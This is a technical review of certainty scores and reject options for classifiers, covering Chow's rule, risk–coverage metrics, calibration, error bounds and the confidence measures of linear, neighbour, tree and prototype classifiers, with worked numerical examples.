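# Certainty Scores for Rejecting Predictions: Wrappers for Any Classifier Compared with Model-Specific Confidence Measures

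## Certainty scores, rejection and what "reliable" means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as benign or malignant for a tumour, or spam or not spam for an email. An ordinary trained classifier makes a prediction for every input, even when that prediction is little better than a guess. A wrong answer is often worse than no answer, because a doctor, an engineer or a slower program could have handled the case instead. Designers therefore give each prediction a certainty score, a number that is higher when the prediction is more likely to be right, and have the system withhold predictions whose score is too low. This is called rejection, and also selective classification or abstention. The idea goes back at least to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970).

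A certainty score can come from a model-specific measure or from a wrapper. A model-specific measure uses the workings of one family of classifiers, such as the distance to a decision boundary, the share of trees in a forest that vote for the winning class, or a neural network's highest softmax probability (softmax turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one). A wrapper adds or adjusts a score for any trained classifier without changing the classifier. Examples are recalibration and conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. Which to use depends on what the score is for, and "reliable" can mean at least three different things.

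First the notation. Let $f(x)$ be the label the classifier gives to input $x$, $y$ the true label, $s(x)$ the certainty score and $\tau$ a threshold. The system answers $f(x)$ when $s(x) \geq \tau$ and rejects otherwise. On $n$ labelled examples, coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer:

$$c(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) \geq \tau]$$

The accepted error rate is the share of wrong answers among those given:

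$$e(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) \geq \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) \geq \tau]}$$

Most of the literature calls this second quantity selective risk. It is undefined when the system rejects every input, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports it as undefined rather than zero, because a zero would make a system that never answers look perfect. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) calls a reject option "global" if it uses one threshold for all inputs and "local" if it uses a separate threshold for each class or region of the input space.

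### Chow's rule

Suppose we know the true probability of every class for every input. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a rejection always has a loss of $d$. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class for input $x$. Answering with that class has an expected loss of $1 - m(x)$, and no other class has a lower expected loss. Chow's rule chooses the option with the lower expected loss, so it rejects when $m(x) < 1 - d$.

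This rule is optimal because the overall expected loss is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on another. Choosing the action with the lower expected loss for each input therefore minimizes the overall loss. With $d = 0.2$, the system answers only when it is at least 80% sure. With $K$ classes, $m(x)$ can't fall below $1/K$, so rejection never reduces the expected loss once $d$ reaches $1 - 1/K$. For two classes, this threshold is $d = 1/2$, half the loss from an error.

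Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rates alone. Lower $d$ slightly, and the newly rejected inputs are those whose chance of error is almost exactly $d$. The share of all inputs answered wrongly therefore falls by $d$ times the newly rejected share, and adding up these steps gives the whole error curve without a single label. (All of this needs the true probabilities.)

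The penalty for rejecting a prediction is often hard to set, because it means deciding, for example, how many minutes of a radiologist's time equal one missed tumour. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's formulation with two that need no such penalty: maximise coverage while keeping the accepted error rate under a limit, or minimise the accepted error rate while keeping coverage above a floor. They prove that all three have optimal strategies of the same form. The strategy accepts inputs whose chance of error is below a cut-off, rejects those above it and, if necessary, accepts those exactly on it with a set probability. When the accepted error rate is limited, the cut-off is usually higher than the limit. Under a 5% limit, for example, the best strategy usually accepts some predictions whose own chance of error is above 5%,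 because surer predictions bring the average down.

The optimal strategy therefore only requires ranking the inputs by their chance of error. Any score that preserves this ranking will work if the cut-off is set to match. Chow's cut-off of $1 - d$ also requires the score to be an actual probability, because the cut-off is derived from the penalty for rejecting an input. Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities. When the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule is no longer optimal, and separate thresholds for each class can give a better trade-off.

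### Ten predictions

A small example is enough to introduce the usual measurements. A classifier makes ten predictions, and the third, seventh and ninth are wrong.

| Rank | Score | Prediction | Coverage down to here | Accepted error rate | Same, with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 | 0 |
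| 4 | 0.90 | right | 40% | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | 50% | 1/5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 1/6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.70 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.65 | right | 80% | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | 100% | 3/10 | 3/10 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts six of the ten predictions, and one of them is wrong, so coverage is 60% and the error rate among accepted predictions is 1 in 6. A perfect ranking would place all three errors last, so the system could accept the other seven predictions without error.

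Plotting the fifth column against the fourth gives the accepted-error curve, also called the risk–coverage curve. The accuracy-reject curve shows the same information, with accuracy in place of error and rejection rate in place of coverage. The accepted-error curve doesn't rise steadily. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 doubles the accepted error rate, from 1/6 to 1/3, because the error at rank 3 is still accepted, along with fewer correct predictions.

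Curves from larger test sets are smoother. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plot one for a network on 10,000 test images from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. The network misclassifies about 29% of all images, but only about 6% of the half with the highest softmax probability. A perfect ranking would have kept the error at zero up to 71% coverage.

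### Ranking

"Reliable" can mean, first, that wrong predictions are accepted last. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. The example has 7 right and 3 wrong predictions, which form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Two right predictions outscore the error at rank 3, five outscore the one at rank 7, and six outscore the one at rank 9, so the AUROC is 13/21, or about 0.62.

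AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a classifier makes. Suppose two classifiers each make 100 predictions. The first makes one error, ranked in the middle by certainty, so its AUROC is about 0.5. The second makes 40 errors, all ranked last, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet at 90% coverage the first is wrong about 1% of the time and the second 33%. This problem disappears when the classifiers are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in that case, one score's ROC curve dominates another's exactly when its accepted-error curve does. AUROC is therefore a fair way to compare several scores on one classifier, but it is risky for comparing classifiers whose accuracies differ.

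The area under the accepted-error curve (AURC) reflects both accuracy and ranking. Averaging the fifth column of the table gives an AURC of 0.212. Geifman and colleagues subtract the area for a perfect ranking, 0.065 in this example, to get the excess area (E-AURC) of 0.147. Lower is better, and an E-AURC of zero means the ranking is perfect. They meant the subtraction to make scores comparable across problems, but later work found that E-AURC still varies with the classifier's accuracy.

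Both areas put a great deal of weight on confident errors. The mistake at rank 3 enters every average from the third row down, first as 1/3, then as 1/4, and so on to 1/10. It alone contributes 0.143 of the 0.212, about two thirds. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a case on CIFAR-10 where AURC favoured the method with both lower accuracy and worse AUROC. A handful of confident failures, out of 446 in all, had tipped the balance, and the pictures behind such failures were ambiguous or mislabelled. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides accepted errors by all inputs and not just by the accepted ones. With $a$ for accuracy, it comes to

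$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

which is 0.125 for the ten predictions, against 0.045 for a perfect ranking. Changing the metric matters in practice: it altered the top three of 13 certainty scores on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues tried.

A large E-AURC does not prove that a score is bad, because the perfect ranking used for comparison sorts predictions by how they turned out. If each of the ten predictions had a 70% chance of being right, no score could have ranked them better than chance, and we would still expect E-AURC to be above zero. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, bound the distance from the perfect curve by a sum of terms, only one of which is bad ordering. The others come from label noise, a weak classifier, a small test set, imperfect training and changed data.

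These areas also don't distinguish a serious error from a trivial one. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks get the same AURC and E-AURC, however much those errors differ in severity. Averages over classes can mislead too. Fischer and Wollstadt tested rejection on 147 adrenal tumours, of which 45 were malignant. As the threshold rose, accuracy on the accepted cases went up while precision and recall went down. Hasler and Fischer (2024), in *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, recommend plotting the full table of true against predicted classes at every coverage, because a standard curve doesn't show whether the system is rejecting ill or healthy patients.

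Papers even differ in how they calculate the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the trapezoid rule and divides by the width of the coverage range. On the ten predictions, this method gives 0.219, while the plain average gives 0.212. The difference is harmless within one paper, but it is a reason not to compare areas across papers.

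### Calibration

The second meaning is that the numbers can be taken at face value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated score by

$$P(f(X) = Y \mid s(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that of 100 predictions with score 0.8, about 80 are right. The ten predictions have an average score of 0.796 and an accuracy of 0.70, so their scores are too high overall.

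Expected calibration error, or ECE, refines this comparison. It sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by score, takes the difference between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the absolute differences, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends heavily on $M$. With two equal bins between 0 and 1, all ten predictions fall in the upper one and ECE is 0.096. With ten bins it is 0.186. With a hundred, each prediction has its own bin and ECE is 0.354. Ten predictions are far too few, but ECE remains sensitive to $M$ on realistic test sets, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites several studies that document this sensitivity and a built-in bias. On small samples, a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher measured calibration error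 than a mediocre one, according to *Random Forest Calibration* (2025).

ECE also doesn't measure how well a score ranks predictions. If all ten predictions had the score 0.70, ECE would fall to zero, but AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the score would be useless for choosing what to reject. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives a similar example, a two-class problem where the classifier gives the first class a probability of 60% for every example because 60% of examples belong to it. Calibration describes groups of predictions, and predictions with the same calibrated score may differ widely in their actual chance of being right.

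A score can also rank predictions perfectly while being badly calibrated, as when every right prediction scores 0.2 and every wrong one 0.1. Any strictly increasing transformation of a score preserves the order of predictions, so it doesn't change which ones are accepted at each coverage, or the AUROC, AURC and E-AURC. Rabanser and Papernot build on this to argue that recalibrating with such a transformation can't improve selection. For the same reason, AURC can miss a collapse in calibration. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark of how well detectors of shadows in overhead images transfer to new places, reports that AURC worsened by 0.136 when computed from right-or-wrong error, and by 0.315 when computed from log-loss, which depends on the probabilities themselves. The two figures are in different units, so their ratio means little.

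In real data, the two properties still often go together. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) tested a model on 25 medical conditions and found that selective performance was worse for conditions where calibration on the positive class was worse. This correlation across conditions doesn't show that recalibrating the scores would have improved the selection, because a rare, difficult condition could easily cause both problems.

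### A bound on the accepted error rate

The third meaning is a guarantee about the answers the system gives, for instance that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of them will be wrong in the long run. An observed error rate doesn't provide this guarantee by itself. One error in six accepted predictions is 17%, but with so small a sample the standard one-sided 95% upper limit for the true rate is 58%, even if the threshold was fixed in advance. A useful limit requires a large enough calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training.

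If scores were perfectly calibrated, a score of $p$ would mean a chance $p$ of being right, so at most a fraction $1-\tau$ of the predictions accepted at threshold $\tau$ would be wrong. A low ECE does not guarantee this bound. With an ECE of 0.02, a tenth of the predictions can be overrated by 20 percentage points, and those may be exactly the ones the system accepts. This is why *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a different measure, the average distance between the target error rate on accepted predictions and the rate achieved on test data.

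A bound on the error rate among accepted predictions can also hold when the score ranks errors poorly. The image classifier in Gogulapati's study errs on 7.08% of test images, so a 10% limit would hold even with random scores. Poor ranking reduces coverage instead. With a 5% limit and 1,000 calibration images, a score based on entropy (how evenly the probability spreads over the classes) accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. A score that added a distance signal to the softmax signals ranked errors worse, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.923. Its error rate was also well under the limit, at 2.21%, but it accepted only 80.61% of the images. With 250 calibration images, it could not certify the 5% limit at all. These results come from one network trained once on one dataset, so the exact figures won't carry over, but with a valid bound, a poor score should still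 lead to more rejections rather than an error rate above the limit.

### Ambiguous inputs, novel inputs and shifted data

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity rejection applies where the classifier can't recover the right relation between input and label. The classes may overlap, so that identical-looking tumours are sometimes benign and sometimes malignant, or the classifier may be too simple for the true boundary, like a straight line fitted to a curve. More training data of the same kind won't fix either problem. Novelty rejection applies to an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph from a broken sensor or an animal of a species the classifier has no class for.

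A score that suits one purpose may be worthless for the other. Most common classifiers model the probability of each class given the input, but not how usual the input is, so they can assign a very high probability to a class even when the input is far from every training example. A density model measures how common similar inputs are but not which class they belong to, so an input in a dense region where two classes overlap gets a high density score even though its class is uncertain.

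Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue for using two scores, each with its own threshold, and answering only if the input passes both. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at spotting handwritten digits as foreign, but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar images. In their experiments, a separate novelty score clearly helped when the foreign inputs were very different from the training classes, but added little when they were similar, which is arguably the more important case.

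Novelty concerns a single input, whereas distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was fitted on and the data it meets in use. Shift can happen without any input looking new. If accepted predictions are wrong 2% of the time on routine cases and 20% on hard ones, and 10% of accepted cases are hard, the error rate on accepted cases is 3.8%. If a clinic then starts taking referrals and half of its accepted cases are hard, the rate rises to 11% with the same classifier, score and threshold. Rabanser and Papernot measured the effect of shift on corrupted images and on tissue slides from a different hospital system. Accuracy on accepted inputs fell further below that of a perfect ranking as the shift grew stronger.

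Statistical guarantees assume that the data distribution doesn't shift. They usually require exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration examples with future ones wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, which aren't independent, so exchangeability is the weaker requirement. Gogulapati's certificates require independent draws. Under either condition, a bound applies to the average over the whole stream of inputs and doesn't guarantee anything about an individual patient or picture.

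### When a score is added and what access it needs

A certainty score is "post-hoc" if it is applied after training. Every wrapper is post-hoc, but some post-hoc scores aren't wrappers because they don't work with every classifier. The distance signal in Gogulapati's experiment is post-hoc, since the network stays frozen, but it requires the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. A decision tree doesn't compute such numbers, and a company that sells predictions over the internet may not reveal those numbers.

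Hendrickx and colleagues sort certainty scores by whether they use only the classifier's labels, its output scores, or its internal properties. Almost every classifier provides labels, but a score built from them, such as the level of agreement among several classifiers, leaves out information that a particular classifier could provide. Internal properties are probably more informative, but a score that uses them works only for one family of classifiers. Most work uses output scores as a compromise. Scores that require retraining the classifier need the most access to it.

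The survey also distinguishes three architectures by how information flows at prediction time. A separated rejector uses only the input and filters it before the classifier runs. A dependent rejector uses something the classifier produces. An integrated rejector is part of the classifier, which has "reject" as an extra possible output.

| Access needed | Example of a score or rejector | When added | Architecture |
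|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs, not the classifier | Density of training examples around the input | Any time | Separated |
| Predicted labels | Agreement among several classifiers | After training | Dependent |
| Output scores | Highest class probability, entropy | After training | Dependent |
| Internal features | Distance to the centre of the predicted class | After training | Dependent |
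| Retraining | Network trained with its own reject output | During training | Integrated |

The rows are typical cases, and other methods can combine the columns' properties differently. The survey describes a pair of neural networks, one to predict and one to reject, that learn jointly under a single loss function but run independently afterwards. The rejector is therefore separated, even though it is added during training. An ensemble of five networks requires the means to train all five, but each trains in the ordinary way and the certainty score is an average taken at the end.

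Training the classifier and the certainty score together lets the classifier stop fitting inputs that will be rejected, which may improve its predictions on the rest. But each such method needs its own algorithm, and changing the rejection rate can mean retraining from scratch. Adding the score afterwards is popular largely because it leaves the classifier unchanged and lets the user move the threshold without retraining.

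## Certainty measures of linear, neighbour, tree and prototype classifiers

A certainty score based on a classifier's internal workings usually takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier computes the necessary numbers anyway when it chooses a class. These numbers measure different things in different families of classifiers, and the differences matter most for inputs far from the training data.

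Suppose the training data have two features, with class A clustered around (0, 0) and class B around (4, 0). A sensible boundary is the vertical line where the first feature equals 2. A near input at (1, 0) is 1 unit from the centre of A and 3 from the centre of B. A far input at about (−49, 88) is 101 units from the centre of A and 103 from the centre of B. Both inputs are on A's side of the line, so the classifier labels both A, even though no training example is near the far input.

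### Distance to the boundary

A linear classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Dividing by the length of $w$ gives the signed distance to the boundary:

$$\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|}$$

The certainty score is the absolute value of this distance. It ranks errors well when most of them come from overlapping classes, because the classes overlap around the boundary. But the near input scores 1 and the far input scores 51, so the system assigns much more certainty to the input for which it has less evidence. Moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change the score, so an input at (1, 1000) would also score 1.

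The distance has no upper limit either, so a value of 3 may indicate an almost certain prediction on one dataset and a mediocre one on another. *Mitigating Concept Drift via Rejection* (Göpfert, Hammer and Wersing, 2018) applies the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ to $w \cdot x + b$ to get a number between 0 and 1. With $w$ of length 1, this gives the predicted class a certainty of 0.73 for the near input and over 0.999 for the far one. Platt scaling fits the slope and offset of this sigmoid to labelled data to make the result closer to a real probability.

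A support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training examples, and a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) can make this boundary curved. With the common Gaussian kernel, the score is a constant plus a sum of terms that shrink to zero with distance from the stored training examples. Far from the data, the score therefore levels off at the constant instead of continuing to rise, and the system rejects remote inputs only if the constant is below the threshold.

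### Votes of the nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and gives each input the most common label among the $k$ examples closest to it. The simplest certainty score is the share of those neighbours with that label. Dalitz (2009) notes in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that this share approaches the true class probability only as both $k$ and the number of training examples become very large. With five neighbours, the share can take only a few values, and it does not depend on how close the neighbours are.

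Göpfert and colleagues weight each neighbour by the inverse of its distance, both to choose the label $\hat{y}$ and to compute the certainty:

$$c(x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = \hat{y}} 1/d(x, x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/d(x, x_i)}$$

Suppose two neighbours with label A are at distances 1 and 2, and three with label B are at distance 4. A has a total weight of 1.5 and B has 0.75, so the weighted rule predicts A with a certainty of 0.67, while a plain vote would have chosen B. Adding 100 to each distance makes the weights almost equal, and the rule then predicts B with a certainty of 0.59, close to the plain share of 3/5. The formula depends only on ratios of distances, which are close to 1 for remote inputs, so the weighting has little effect on them. If all five neighbours have the same label, the numerator equals the denominator and the certainty is 1, however far away they are.

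Dalitz describes another score, proposed by Dasarathy, that does react to distance. It is one minus the ratio of the distance to the nearest training example to the distance to the nearest example of any other class. With one training example at each centre, it would be 0.67 for the near input and 0.02 for the far one. However, it depends on only two training examples, so one mislabelled example close to the input can ruin it.

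For inputs from unknown classes, Dalitz argues for a separate threshold on an absolute distance, such as the average distance to the $k$ neighbours. This average has no fixed range, so the threshold has to be chosen for each dataset. Conformal prediction can also use neighbour distances, by comparing them with those of labelled examples. Thresholds for the inverse-distance score shouldn't be set from the training examples' own scores, because each example has a distance of zero to its stored copy and therefore a certainty of 1.

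### Leaf frequencies in trees and forests

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether the first feature is below 2, until the input reaches a leaf. The certainty is the share of training examples in that leaf that belong to the predicted class. A leaf with 19 examples of class A and one of class B gives a certainty of 0.95, while a leaf with only three examples, all of class A, gives 1 despite very little evidence.

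A random forest reduces this problem by training many trees on resampled data and averaging their leaf frequencies. If $n_t(x)$ is the number of training examples in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$, and $n_{t,j}(x)$ is the number of those in class $j$, the certainty of a forest with $T$ trees is

$$c(x) = \max_j \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{n_{t,j}(x)}{n_t(x)}$$

The average class frequency differs from the share of trees that vote for the winning class. If an input reaches a leaf with 60% class A examples in every tree, the vote share is 1 but the average frequency is 0.6. Göpfert and colleagues chose the average because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in earlier experiments that it correlates strongly with the true class probability.

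Averaging over trees doesn't help with remote inputs. The outermost leaves of a tree extend indefinitely, so a tree that splits only on whether the first feature is below 2 puts the near and far inputs in the same leaf and gives them the same certainty. Once an input is beyond the last split in every tree, moving it further out doesn't change its certainty.

The distance from an input to a tree's decision boundary can also serve as a score. Fischer (2016), in *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces*, uses a version proposed by Alvarez and colleagues, the shortest distance from the input to an edge of its leaf where the predicted class changes. Two inputs in the same leaf can then have different scores, but the score can again grow without limit as an input moves away from the data.

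### Relative similarity in prototype classifiers

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) represents each class by one or more labelled points called prototypes. Training moves the prototypes to reduce errors, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest one. If $d^+$ is the distance from the input to the nearest prototype and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of another class, relative similarity is

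$$r(x) = \frac{d^- - d^+}{d^- + d^+}$$

The score is 0 on the boundary and 1 at a prototype. It needs no extra storage or fitting, because the usual training method already computes both distances. With prototypes at the two class centres, the near input scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, while the far one scores (103 − 101)/(103 + 101), or about 0.01. The difference between the distances is the same for both inputs, but for the far one it is tiny compared with their sum, so any ordinary threshold rejects that input. LVQ usually works with squared distances, which give scores of 0.8 and 0.02.

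| Certainty score | Near input | Far input |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the linear boundary | 1 | 51 |
| Sigmoid of that distance | 0.73 | over 0.999 |
| Weighted vote, five neighbours all in A | 1 | 1 |
| Leaf with 19 of 20 examples in A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Relative similarity | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Relative similarity and Dasarathy's score both depend only on the ratio $d^+/d^-$ and fall as it rises, so they would rank all inputs identically if every training example were a prototype. Using a few trained prototypes instead makes relative similarity less sensitive to a single bad label.

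The accepted region has an exact shape. Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues (2024), in *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification*, show that with two prototypes and a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the accepted inputs for each class form a ball. With squared distances and prototypes a distance $D$ apart, its radius is

$$\frac{D\sqrt{1-\theta^2}}{2\theta}$$

In the example, $D = 4$, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a radius of about 3.5. A threshold of 0.02 gives a radius of 100, and the far input is only just outside the ball. Relative similarity therefore rejects every input beyond some distance, but that distance can be very large when the threshold is low.

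Brinkrolf and colleagues saw this on the adrenal tumour data, which has 32 steroid measurements per patient. At low thresholds, the classifier rejected cases between the benign and malignant classes. It started rejecting outliers only at a threshold of about 0.7, and after the first few, rejecting more of them didn't improve accuracy.

The score also doesn't show a doctor why the system rejected a case, because a borderline patient and a faulty measurement can both score close to 0. Brinkrolf and colleagues therefore call a rejected input borderline if it lies inside a double cone whose tips are the two prototypes, and an outlier otherwise. To test this, they altered the data of patients that the system had accepted. Blending a benign case with a malignant one produced a borderline case 76–82% of the time and an outlier less than 0.2% of the time. Adding strong random noise to five of the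 measurements produced an outlier 61% of the time and a borderline case 7% of the time.

Many LVQ classifiers also learn how much weight each feature has in the distance. In the same experiments, noise in any feature was likely to produce an outlier when distances were computed without these weights, but with them the effect depended on the weight of the noisy feature. An input that is abnormal only in a feature with little weight may therefore be accepted.

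Rejecting remote inputs also has a drawback. On two overlapping artificial clusters, Fischer found that relative similarity with a learned distance matched the best possible rule up to about 25% rejection. Beyond that, accuracy on the accepted inputs dropped because the system was rejecting remote inputs it had classified correctly. The distance to the nearest prototype, used alone as an outlier score, did poorly on four benchmark datasets, where ambiguity caused most errors.

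Prototype classifiers can also use the distance to the boundary. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* that this score has no fixed range and is closely related to a support vector machine's score. With a learned distance metric, the distance to the boundary did about as well as relative similarity in Fischer's benchmarks, and both matched or beat the class probabilities from a probabilistic form of LVQ. Relative similarity's advantage is therefore mainly on novel inputs, which those benchmarks hardly tested.

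### One threshold or several

Chow's rule implies that one global threshold is enough if a score is the true probability that the prediction is correct. The geometric scores above are not guaranteed to be true probabilities, so the same score may correspond to different chances of being correct in different parts of the input space. Local thresholds, one for each region, can correct for this. The regions can be the areas closest to each prototype, the leaves of a tree or the predicted classes.

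*Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015) uses an artificial dataset to show how a global threshold on relative similarity can fail. The dataset has five clusters in a row, each its own class, with very different spreads. The second cluster is centred at 44 with a standard deviation of 20, and the third at 85 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the prototypes are at the cluster centres. An input at 64 almost certainly belongs to the second cluster, since it is one standard deviation from that centre and 42 from the third. But it is 20 units from one prototype and 21 from the other, so its relative similarity is only 0.05 with squared distances. An input at 85.5, one standard deviation from the centre of the third cluster, scores over 0.99. A global threshold strict enough for the third cluster needlessly rejects much of the second.

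Choosing local thresholds is a budgeting problem. Raising a region's threshold rejects more errors but also more correct predictions, and the aim is to reject as many errors as possible for a given number of correct predictions lost. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, the system can afford to lose three correct predictions across three regions:

| Correct predictions rejected in the region | Errors rejected, region 1 | Errors rejected, region 2 | Errors rejected, region 3 |
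|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | – | 20 |

Losing one correct prediction in each region rejects 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors, while losing three correct predictions in region 3 rejects 3 + 2 + 20 = 25. Dynamic programming finds the best combination exactly by building it up one region at a time, but its running time grows with the square of the number of examples. A greedy method, which repeatedly takes the largest available gain, needs time proportional to the number of examples and gave almost the same accuracy-reject curves.

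They then compared global and local thresholds on two artificial and four benchmark datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. They set the local thresholds on the training data and measured accuracy on the test data. The three LVQ classifiers had one prototype per class. One estimated class probabilities, another learned a single distance measure for the whole input space, and the most flexible learned a separate distance measure for each prototype. The last two used relative similarity.

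Local thresholds clearly helped the two simpler classifiers on the row of five clusters. The most flexible classifier reached the best possible accuracy with either kind of threshold, because its separate distance measures had already adjusted for the different spreads. On two ordinary overlapping clusters, the choice of threshold made almost no difference to any of the three classifiers.

The benchmarks showed a similar pattern. In a task with seven types of outdoor image patch, described by 19 numerical features, local thresholds helped the simpler classifiers. The most flexible one was 95% accurate, and rejecting 10% of inputs raised this by 3 points. A support vector machine was 97% accurate on the same data without rejecting anything, so a better classifier may improve accuracy nearly as much as a good reject option.

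Fischer extended the comparison to decision trees and support vector machines. Trees gained from local thresholds on several datasets, while support vector machines gained little or nothing. Each extra threshold also has to be fitted, and there were signs of overfitting on a small dataset of breast cancer patients, though only when the system rejected more than 80% of them. Local thresholds sometimes could not be set because the classifier made hardly any errors on its training data. Setting them on separate labelled data would probably have been safer.

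On the adrenal tumour data, Fischer and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 random splits. Global and local thresholds gave about the same accuracy up to 10% rejection. Beyond that, local thresholds gave higher accuracy, similar to that of a support vector machine. The LVQ classifier used only two prototypes, while the support vector machine stored 31 training examples on average.

Higher accuracy here doesn't necessarily mean better decisions about the malignant cases. Fischer and Wollstadt showed this in their test on these tumours, where precision and recall fell. They also tested the breast cancer data and a dataset for predicting the fat content of meat, both with unbalanced classes, and concluded that accuracy alone overestimated performance there too.

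### Rejection when the data keep changing

The experiments so far used fixed datasets, but Göpfert and colleagues tested rejection on data streams with drift, which is distribution shift over time. The relation between inputs and labels changed in seven of their twelve streams, and only the distribution of inputs changed in the other five. The streams ranged from 4,000 to 829,201 examples. The classifiers predicted each example's label, then learned from the true label before the next example arrived.

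Three of the four classifiers used weighted neighbour votes but differed in which past examples they kept. The fourth was an adaptive random forest, which replaces trees that no longer suit the data. Averaged over all streams and classifiers, rejecting 10% of the inputs raised accuracy by 3.19 percentage points, and rejecting 20% raised it by 5.64. The gains from rejecting 20% ranged from 1.17 to 10.07 points. A classifier that is wrong 15% of the time would gain about 9.4 points from rejecting 10% of inputs if every rejected input were one it would get wrong.

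The gains would probably be somewhat smaller in a system in use. The accuracy-reject curves were calculated from the certainties over each whole stream, so the threshold for rejecting 10% was known only in hindsight. Many real systems also receive the true labels late or never.

Even so, rejection with a fixed threshold adapted to hard periods to some extent. In a stream of images of outdoor objects, accuracy dropped sharply between examples 1,700 and 2,200. The best neighbour classifier rejected many more inputs during that period, and its accuracy on the accepted inputs did not drop notably.

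Rejection worked much less well for a linear classifier in a separate test. The data came from two rectangles, one for each class, that moved through each other and ended up on opposite sides. Göpfert and colleagues also flipped every seventh label. An online perceptron, which adjusts its linear boundary after every example, was surprisingly accurate, but rejection hardly improved its accuracy. A neighbour classifier using a window of recent examples rejected more inputs as the rectangles overlapped, and its accuracy on the accepted inputs rose. One likely reason is that the distance to a boundary doesn't measure whether the boundary is still in the right place. If the boundary is out of date, the inputs furthest on the wrong side get the highest certainty. The neighbour classifier's score can fall as soon as examples with conflicting labels enter its window.

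Fischer and Wollstadt later wrote that the first attempts at rejection under drift showed no significant improvement from a fixed threshold. This fits the perceptron results but is hard to reconcile with the average gains on the twelve streams.

The neighbour classifiers had a different weakness. Many inputs tied at a certainty of exactly 1 because all their neighbours agreed, and no threshold can separate tied inputs. If 70% of inputs have full certainty, the system can't lower its coverage to 60% without breaking ties arbitrarily, and it can't reject the errors among those 70%. Many of the neighbour classifiers' accuracy-reject curves therefore ended before reaching 100% accuracy. To break the ties, Göpfert and colleagues suggest using absolute distances or averaging over several neighbour classifiers. Estimated probabilities can also tie. When Fischer fitted a Gaussian mixture to each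 class in the meat data, nearly every prediction had a probability close to 1, so there was almost no curve to plot.

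## Confidence measures of neural networks

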